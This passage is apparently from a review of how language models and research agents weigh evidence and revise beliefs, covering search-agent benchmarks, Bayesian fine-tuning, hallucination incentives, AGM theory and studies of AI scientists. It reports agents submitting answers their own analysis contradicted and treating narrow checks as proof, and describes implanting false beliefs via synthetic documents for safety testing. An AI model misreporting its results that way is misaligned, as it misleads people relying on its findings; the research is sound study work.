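| ReSearch | 38.3% | 41% | 5% |
| Search-R1 | 39.3% | 23% | 19% |
| ASearcher | 39.8% | 34% | 4% |

Reinforcement learning raised answer scores and reduced premature answers but did not raise groundedness. The model with worked examples had the highest groundedness score, 0.27, above every trained agent, and Search-R1 scored only 0.08. In one trace, an agent was asked to find the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a page naming the comedian Jack Dee, ignored it, kept searching to clarify which series the question meant, and eventually gave the right answer. A reward for correct answers is the same for this trace as for one in which the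 agent reads the page and reports what it found.

The labelling rules count any step that contains only a plan, such as "Next, find out who won in 2001", as ungrounded. Such steps lower the groundedness score even though they make no factual claim that a page could support. The rule partly explains why every agent scored below 0.2 on planning steps. On steps that drew conclusions from search results, Search-R1 scored 0.63 and ASearcher 0.56. The trained agents' low total scores may therefore reflect how many plans they wrote as well as how badly they reasoned.

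The recovery measure has a similar problem, because it also counts a trace as recovered if its final answer is correct. ASearcher had both the best recovery and the best answers, but some of the link between the two follows from the definition. Agents recovered from poor evidence fastest when they refined a query or followed up on a result, while repeating the same query hardly helped.

The calibration results show that behaviour changed, but less than the drop in premature answers suggests. Overall calibration error fell only from 0.329 for the base model to 0.309 for the trained agents, which more often failed to answer when they had good evidence. The measure also counts another search as an error when an agent already has good evidence, so it would penalise an agent for checking whether a second, independent source agreed. The paper gives a figure of 76.5% for trained agents answering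 before they had sufficient evidence, and does not reconcile it with the much lower rates in the table.

In a further experiment, Shao and colleagues had one agent write the answer from evidence that another had collected. Search-R1's answers scored 1.27 points higher on average than the original ones. The largest gains, 2.42 points on average, came when other agents answered from the base model's evidence. The base model apparently found useful pages but used them poorly, although its low starting score also left more room for improvement. Finding evidence and weighing it seem to be partly separate skills, even in agents built on the same model.

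### Which sources models believe

SeekBench counts a step as grounded if a retrieved page supports it, whether or not the page is right. When pages contradict each other, the agent also has to decide which to believe. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested this with artificial conflicts between documents. Models consistently preferred sources with a reputation for credibility, even when they could decline to choose. But the preferences models stated when asked directly often differed from the ones they acted on, and repeating a claim could make a model favour a less credible source.

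This is the mistake of counting a copied report twice, and telling models about credibility in the prompt did not fix it well enough. Combining such prompts with a new fine-tuning method made models insensitive to repetition while preserving their preferences among sources. Ignoring repetition is right for copies, but if two newspapers had separately sent reporters to the factory, their agreement should raise the credence from 0.43 to 0.69. The experiments used English text in an artificial setting and did not establish whether the method works in more realistic ones.

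### Teaching models to update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can combine evidence when its source is reliable. A simulated user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user has a fixed preference, hidden from the model, about each feature. The model recommends a flight, learns which one the user wanted, and should do better in the next round.

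There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts by treating them all as equally likely. After the user makes a choice, it rules out those who would have chosen differently. If the user takes a short, direct flight for $750 over a long one with two stops for $100, the program can rule out everyone who cares only about saving money. The user might still like short flights, direct flights or even expensive ones. A later choice between flights that differ only in stops would help to distinguish these preferences.

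The exact program picked the user's flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 Mini reached 42%, people 47%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%, and the best untrained model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, 58%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

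Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, training some copies on the choices of an assistant that always chose the right flight and others on those of the Bayesian program, which was often wrong in early rounds. Training on the program's choices worked better. Gemma reached 76% with this training, compared with 61% after training on the right answers. A plausible reason is that the right answer in the first round depends on preferences that nobody could yet know, while the program's choice depends only on the evidence so far.

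The skill transferred to some extent. On choices between hotels, which had not appeared in training, Gemma scored 37% untrained, 53% after training on right answers and 66% after Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. With human users, whose choices often contradicted their stated preferences, the Bayesian-taught models did better than the exact program.

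Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of the same models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The Bayesian-taught Gemma made the same recommendation as the exact program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the Gemma taught on right answers. Linear probes could recover estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the Bayesian-taught one.

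To test whether the models used these estimates, Tsvilodub and colleagues blended in an average internal vector for users with some strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the new preference implied that it should. Guessing would score about 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the other model 0.52, so only the first clearly met the condition that a state must be used by the model to count as a belief. The edit had to cover many tokens and several layers, because changing a single position had no effect.

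They also fed each model's decoded estimates into the exact program's decision rule. For the Bayesian-taught model, agreement rose only from 84% to 86%, so it was already using nearly all the information the probes could find. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had information about the user that it did not use.

These results show that language models can learn to update much as Bayes' rule requires, and that ordinary training on right answers is a poor way to teach this. They do not establish how well current leading models update. The trained models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether the benefits extend to larger models or to those that reason in words before answering. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* examines a newer system, but a difference from human reasoning would not by itself count against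 GPT-5, given how far people fell short of the exact program on the flight task. That task also leaves out much of a search agent's work, because the simulated users never mislead the model or copy one another.

### What a tool adds to a claim

Agents increasingly get their evidence from tools, some of which are also language models. Suppose an agent asks a tool called "risk expert" about a project, and the tool passes the question to a second language model, which replies "High risk". The software records this reply as a tool result, in the same format as a sensor reading. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that the claim then has the status of an observation even though no observation was made.

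In their terms, the warrant for a claim consists of the observations behind it and the rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds an observation or a rule that has been independently validated. "Semantic laundering" occurs when a weakly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and is then treated as strongly supported without any such step.

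They derive a theorem from three assumptions about common agent software:

1. It treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation.
3. Statements generated by a model can influence which claims it accepts.

They conclude that such a system cannot avoid circular justification, however good its models are. They propose labeling tools by type. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting, transform existing observations. Generators, such as language models, produce claims that the software should never record as observations.

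Romanchuk and Bondar are right that an interface adds no evidence, but their theorem proves less than its name, "Inevitable Self-Licensing", suggests. Its assumptions allow one generated claim to support another, which is not the same as a claim supporting itself. A second doctor's opinion can be good evidence if the doctor examined the patient separately. Similarly, the value of a second model's claim depends on how independent the two models are. If they learned from much the same texts, the second may add little, as with the copied article.

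Their rule that a generator's output is always weak evidence also leaves out the generator's track record. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the SeekBench traces, and its agreement with human experts is a reason to give those labels some weight. If a model outputs "high risk" three times as often for projects that fail as for those that succeed, then by Bayes' rule that output triples the odds of failure, whatever kind of tool the model is.

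Web search does not fit neatly into the three types. A search engine observes that a page contains certain words, but those words may be false, and another language model may have written them. Software that labels a search engine as an observer could therefore still present unverified claims as observations, unless it distinguishes "the page contains the words 'the factory closed'" from "the factory closed".

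### Why models answer when they do not know

An agent that finds its evidence insufficient should say so. Language models often state a plausible falsehood instead, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) present OpenAI's explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. For example, they asked an open model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

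They trace such errors to two stages of training. The first is pre-training on text, where some facts follow no pattern. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a true date and a false one look equally plausible to a model that has not seen the answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid outputs from invalid ones − correction terms,

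where the corrections are small if there are many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. For facts of this kind, they also show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence it learned from was true.

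Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. An agent whose credence in its answer is p expects to score p − (1 − p)c, which is positive only if

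p > c / (1 + c).

The penalty for a wrong answer should therefore be t/(1 − t) if answering is to be worthwhile only above a confidence of t. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The table applies this formula to the agent that has read two reports of a factory closure and has to say whether the factory closed.

| Penalty | Answer only above | Expected score, independent reports (0.69) | Expected score, copied report (0.43) |
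|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.08 | −4.71 |

With no penalty, the agent should claim that the factory closed whether or not the second report was a copy, so the score gives it no reason to check. With a penalty of 1, it should make the claim only if the reports are independent.

*Incentives or Ontology?*, which holds that transformers model text and not the world, replies that no scoring rule can address the cause of hallucination. It argues that a transformer has to produce some continuation, and that a low probability indicates only that similar text is rare, not that the model recognises its own ignorance. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts. The paper accepts that incentives may reduce guessing, but holds that only an external check can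 eliminate it.

The "Licensing Oracle" is a program that compares each proposed answer with a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, every answer it let through was correct. This success cannot show whether false answers come from bad incentives, missing data or the design of transformers, because a checker that has the right answers will block false ones whatever their cause. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers only from a question-answer database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

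The claim that transformers have no internal counterpart to ignorance also conflicts with the experiments on Gemma 2, in which strengthening an "unknown entity" direction made the model refuse to answer. Nor does having to produce tokens force a model to guess, since it can produce tokens that say it doesn't know. The two accounts are closer on pre-training than the rebuttal suggests, because Kalai and colleagues also expect a well-calibrated model to make errors at that stage. They differ on whether later training can teach the model when to abstain. SeekBench gives some support to OpenAI's position, since agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without good evidence much less often than the base model, although they still did so in about a third of traces.

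The rebuttal's doubts about whether incentives can make a model track the truth are better founded. A penalty for wrong answers teaches a model when to stay silent, but it does not give the model the fact it lacks. Even with such a penalty, examiners who believed in phlogiston would reward answers that mentioned it.

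## Belief revision in language models and research agents

An eighteenth-century chemist who believed in phlogiston and weighed a piece of tin before and after burning it ended up with three claims that could not all be true:

1. Metals give off a substance when they burn.
2. Anything that gives off a substance gets lighter.
3. This tin got heavier when it burned.

He could deduce that at least one claim was false, but not which one. Two theories offer standards for revising beliefs in such a case, one for the sentences an agent accepts and the other for how its credences change.

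### Giving up a sentence

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard logical theory in 1985, in "On the Logic of Theory Change". Logicians call it AGM, after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from it. Before the weighing, the chemist's set contains claims 1 and 2, and therefore also the prediction that this tin will get lighter. The theory describes three operations:

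- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing. If the chemist expands his set with claim 3, it becomes contradictory and therefore contains every sentence.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that p no longer follows. To stop believing that the tin did not get heavier, the chemist has to drop claim 1, claim 2 or both.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and keeps the set consistent. It amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion: K * p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

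A rational revision has to satisfy six basic postulates, and two more cover revision by "p and q". The basic six are:

- Closure: the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: it contains p.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing that expansion by p would not have added or kept.
- Vacuity: if p does not conflict with K, the agent keeps all its old beliefs.
- Consistency: the new set is consistent unless p contradicts itself.
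- Extensionality: logically equivalent inputs lead to the same new set.

Extensionality is hard for a language model to satisfy because small changes in wording can change its output. The success postulate is questionable for any truth-seeker because it requires the agent to accept all new information. The theory is therefore best applied after an agent has weighed the source and decided to believe it.

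Philosophers have also attacked the recovery postulate for contraction, which states that removing p and then adding it back restores all the old beliefs. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any child. If a historian then tells him she had a child, recovery requires him to believe again that she had a son, although his only source for that was the novel.

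The AGM postulates do not determine which claim the chemist should drop. Most chemists eventually gave up claim 1, but a few defenders of phlogiston gave up claim 2 and proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Gärdenfors and Makinson later added a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent would be to give them up. The agent has to get that ranking from outside the AGM postulates, such as from its experience of which beliefs held up.

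### Credences that drift in a predictable direction

The second standard is the martingale property, a term from probability theory. It says that an agent's present credence should equal the average of the credences it expects to have after seeing the evidence. For a claim h and possible evidence e,

Σ_e P(e) P(h | e) = P(h).

In the factory example, checking one newspaper would raise the agent's credence from 0.2 to 0.43 with probability 0.28, or lower it to 0.11 with probability 0.72. The average is 0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.11 = 0.2. A fall is more likely than a rise but would be smaller, so the expected change is zero.

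He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this property into a test for language models. They recorded a model's credence at the start and end of its reasoning on many questions and fitted a straight line that predicts the change from the first credence. The slope of the line is the score. Here is an invented case with four questions:

| First credence | Final credence | Change |
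|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The slope is 0.2, because the change grows by 0.02 for every 0.1 increase in the first credence. The model ended up leaning more strongly towards whatever it first favoured. If it could expect to move from 0.8 to 0.86 on average, it should have started at 0.86. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

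The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a paper given its reviews. GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated their credence at each stage. Its estimates correlated with those of two people at 0.88 and 0.72. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions.

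Telling a model to think critically hardly helped; the average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews in which the prompt told the model to stick to its first view, a pattern that is hard to explain. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero, though those estimates were also noisier.

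An agent can score zero on this test without responding to evidence. A dogmatist who never changes a credence scores exactly zero, because the test detects only biased drift.

A forecaster could also get a positive score by updating correctly. For example, if it gives a credence of 0.6 to events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 to events that happen 20% of the time, good evidence will tend to push both credences away from 0.5, making the score positive. In that case, drift would be associated with better forecasts. He et al. found the opposite on forecasting questions, where scores further from zero were associated with larger errors. That supports their interpretation, but they could not show the same link for paper reviews. They studied how models respond to their own reasoning and left the search for outside evidence to later work.

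### Small networks with beliefs about an ordering

An earlier experiment tested both consistency and the response to new evidence. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations that work like "less than" and "greater than". Its sentences could only place one thing before or after another, so the researchers knew exactly which sentences followed from which others.

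The networks had inconsistent beliefs after training, even though each text they learned from was consistent. Betz and Richardson suggest that a voting paradox may explain this. Suppose one text orders three things as a < b < c, a second as b < c < a, and a third as c < a < b. Two of the three texts support a < b, two support b < c, and two support c < a. A network that accepts whatever most texts support accepts all three claims, which cannot all be true.

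Betz and Richardson then had each network write texts expressing its provisional beliefs and trained the network further on those texts. This self-training made the credences more coherent. When they introduced new evidence, networks that kept training on their own texts also updated related beliefs, roughly in line with Bayes' rule. Switching the self-training off showed that the networks needed it to stay coherent.

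They concluded that word predictors can be epistemic agents with beliefs that they revise rationally. The experiment supports this for revision in the AGM sense, where someone supplies a new sentence and the agent has to adjust its other beliefs to fit. The networks gathered no evidence themselves, and the 200 things and one ordering they worked with were fixed from the start.

### Revision in context, in memory and in weights

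An agent built on a language model can hold a belief in its context, its memory or its weights. The context is the text the model is currently processing. The memory is a file or database that the agent writes to and reads in later sessions. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted.

When an agent's weights, context or saved notes change, the other two may not. Suppose a model's weights associate Lionel Messi with Paris Saint-Germain, and a user tells it that he has joined Inter Miami. The model can answer correctly for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same. If an agent using the model saves the new club to its memory, older notes may still list him as playing in the French league and living in Paris. An ordinary file does not record that those notes depended on the old club.

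In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared changing a model's context with changing its weights. They introduced 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They did this with a persuasive system prompt, with edits to particular associations in the weights, and with fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the false fact were true.

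When given the facts in a prompt, the model used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Direct editing often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged, the same problem as with the notes about Messi. Fine-tuning on documents worked best. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this when it wrote recipes and estimated how long ovens last, and models kept most such beliefs through four rounds of debate.

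The prompted model's behaviour is more like supposition than belief. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary Qwen model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They trained this habit away because they wanted models that would believe a false scenario during safety tests. After training on ten thousand facts, the model acted on new facts from the prompt without mentioning their source in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. This would be a loss for an inquirer, because an agent that cannot separate what someone has just told it from what it already knew will find it hard to withdraw a claim when the source turns out to be unreliable.

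Whether the training documents were reliable also had little effect on what models believed. Slocum and colleagues began each document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the most absurd facts, even though the models recognised the warning when asked about it. In AGM's terms, this training satisfied the success postulate even when the agent had good reason to reject the input. It did worse on consistency, since a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

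Reasoning for longer rarely undid the training. Slocum and colleagues had a fine-tuned Qwen model reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, and it changed its position in at most 10% of cases. One trace included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but the model's final answer was still 450°F. A person who had read 40,000 documents in favour of 450°F might also be hard to persuade. Some of this resistance could therefore be reasonable, but the notices should have reduced it and mostly did not.

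Agents can use memory to keep their beliefs connected to the evidence. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) compared a planning agent with one that had to maintain a record of its hypotheses. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on stating and updating a belief, though it may have changed its mind without recording it. The other agent recorded an initial credence for each hypothesis, linked every change to a piece of evidence, and ended with a verdict. This record shows what to reconsider if a piece of evidence proves false, but the agent may still have misinterpreted the evidence.

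### How research agents respond to a refutation

In the largest study of this question, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Others required discovering something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution or how the resistors in a circuit were connected. Each agent combined one of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B) with one of two simple programs that let the model call tools.

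To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotate a smaller sample of traces, apparently 626. It labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, and linked them with relations such as "this evidence contradicts that hypothesis". The researchers then searched the resulting graphs for patterns.

Overall, 68% of traces contained evidence that the agent never used, 71% contained no revised hypothesis, and 26% contained a revision after contrary evidence. Only 7% brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis. The models differed a good deal:

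| Share of traces with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No hypothesis revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revision after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

In one trace, Claude left a contradiction unresolved while identifying a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated that compound's spectrum, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured signal came from three. It wrote that the molecule was not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the difference to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

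The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and nothing refuted it, so it does not mean that agents ignored 74% of refutations. In Claude's traces, revisions after contrary evidence were more common than unresolved contradictions.

"Evidence never used" is also a broad category. Every tool result counted as evidence, even a list of files, and a single unused result was enough for the category to apply. An agent that made more observations had more chances to leave one unused, which may be why the strongest model did so badly on this measure. The rate was highest on tasks that only required following a procedure, at 82%, compared with 60% on tasks that required testing hypotheses.

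The annotation may have inflated the figure further. The instructions were to add a link only if the text explicitly supported it and to leave out doubtful ones, so evidence that an agent used without saying so would count as ignored. Experts agreed with 95.7% of the annotations they checked, but they were judging existing labels and links, which is not a good way to find missing links. The paper's appendix also has inconsistent revision rates for two models, which are 41% and 21% in the table but 4% and 1% in the text.

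*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) avoids most of these problems by changing the data and checking whether the answer changes. When the evidence for the expected answer was missing, Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit. Some reported that the data did not support an answer but gave the expected one anyway. When the data pointed to a different answer, the agents followed the data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. An agent that knew the right answer from its training might reasonably distrust altered data, but that would not justify presenting the answer as a result of the analysis. The percentages are uncertain because the test covered only 18 tasks in one set and 4 in another.

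*Into the Unknown* (2026) gave agents open research problems, no time limit and up to five retries. Every submission was incomplete or fell short of what a scientist would accept. Agents treated narrow checks as proof that they had met broad requirements, and accepted results despite contrary evidence. When they recognised a shortfall, they tended to report it as a limitation instead of trying another method.

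### Whether present agents seek the truth

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research wrote that agents "are not at present explicitly truth-seeking". The work on self-correction that they cite for this dates from 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. They also write that recent research agents compare sources, evaluate their own intermediate reasoning and backtrack when they find a conflict, which sounds much like truth-seeking.

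The later results show that models can sometimes correct themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41% of traces, and most runs in the altered-data experiment followed the new evidence. The more common problem in these studies is that an agent detects a conflict but does not act on it, as when the agent wrote down the reason to reject the isopropyl ester and then submitted it.

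If "explicitly" means that an agent treats accuracy as a goal that governs what it does next, these results support the claim by Marchal and colleagues fairly well. If an agent with that goal found that its data did not support an answer, it would not give that answer without a warning. An agent might well do so if its training had rewarded expected answers, as the benchmark did by giving credit for them without the evidence. The results give weaker support for a claim about every current system, because the largest study used models from 2024 and 2025.

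Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better agent programs cannot fix the problem and that developers need to train the reasoning itself. In their analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of program for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple programs and gave the agents no memory between tasks. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* shows that a program can at least make an agent state its beliefs and update them. The two results are compatible if such a program changes how agents handle hypotheses more than how well they judge evidence.

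### Neptune and Vulcan

In most of these experiments, the kinds of things an agent could find were decided in advance. The chemistry task of Ríos-García and colleagues included a tool that listed the ions a solution might contain, and the circuit task assumed a network of resistors. In both tasks, an agent could revise its beliefs perfectly without changing its ontology.

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had no such list. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not where their calculations put it. If the observations were right, they had to give up either Newton's law or the assumption that only known bodies affected Uranus. Le Verrier gave up the assumption and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted position.

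In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the Sun was shifting by 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicted. He again proposed unseen matter, this time one or more bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer claimed to have seen such a planet cross the Sun, and astronomers called it Vulcan, but later searches failed to confirm it. This time the error was in Newton's law, and in 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the shift, by then put at 43 arcseconds, without another planet.

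AGM permits either choice in both cases. A ranking of beliefs would have favoured keeping Newton's law both times, because in 1859 astronomers had far better evidence for the law than for the claim that they had found every body near the Sun. Le Verrier's proposal was therefore reasonable even though it was wrong, so the agent also needs to respond correctly when the searches fail.

Under the martingale property, an agent's expected credence after seeing new evidence equals its current credence. Suppose an astronomer has a credence of 0.5 that the planet Vulcan exists, and a search would have a 60% chance of finding it if it exists and no chance if it doesn't. The search then has a 30% chance of success, which would raise his credence to 1. If it fails, his credence should fall to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and after three independent failures to about 0.06. If he instead explains each failure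 away and stays at 0.5, his expected credence before the first search is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This violates the martingale property, because he can predict that searching will, on average, make him more confident.

An artificial agent could copy much of this without new training. A language model can describe an unnamed object, calculate where it should be, save the description and later mark it as refuted. To give up Vulcan, the agent would have to stop affirming that the planet exists and stop using it in its calculations. It would also have to treat the shift in Mercury's orbit as unexplained again, because Vulcan had been the explanation. It could keep its vector for *Vulcan*, just as people who deny that Pegasus exists can remember the name.

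Replacing Newton's law is harder than proposing Neptune, because astronomers already had the concept of a planet. Einstein replaced gravitational force with the curvature of space and time. AGM assumes a fixed language, and Bayes' rule divides credence among hypotheses the agent already has, so neither explains where such an idea comes from. Einstein drew on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann and other mathematicians had developed in the nineteenth century. An agent might similarly combine concepts its model already represents into a kind of thing nobody has described. It would still need a reason to try this when another planet could also account for the data. Repeated failed searches for that planet would provide a reason only if the agent counted them as evidence.
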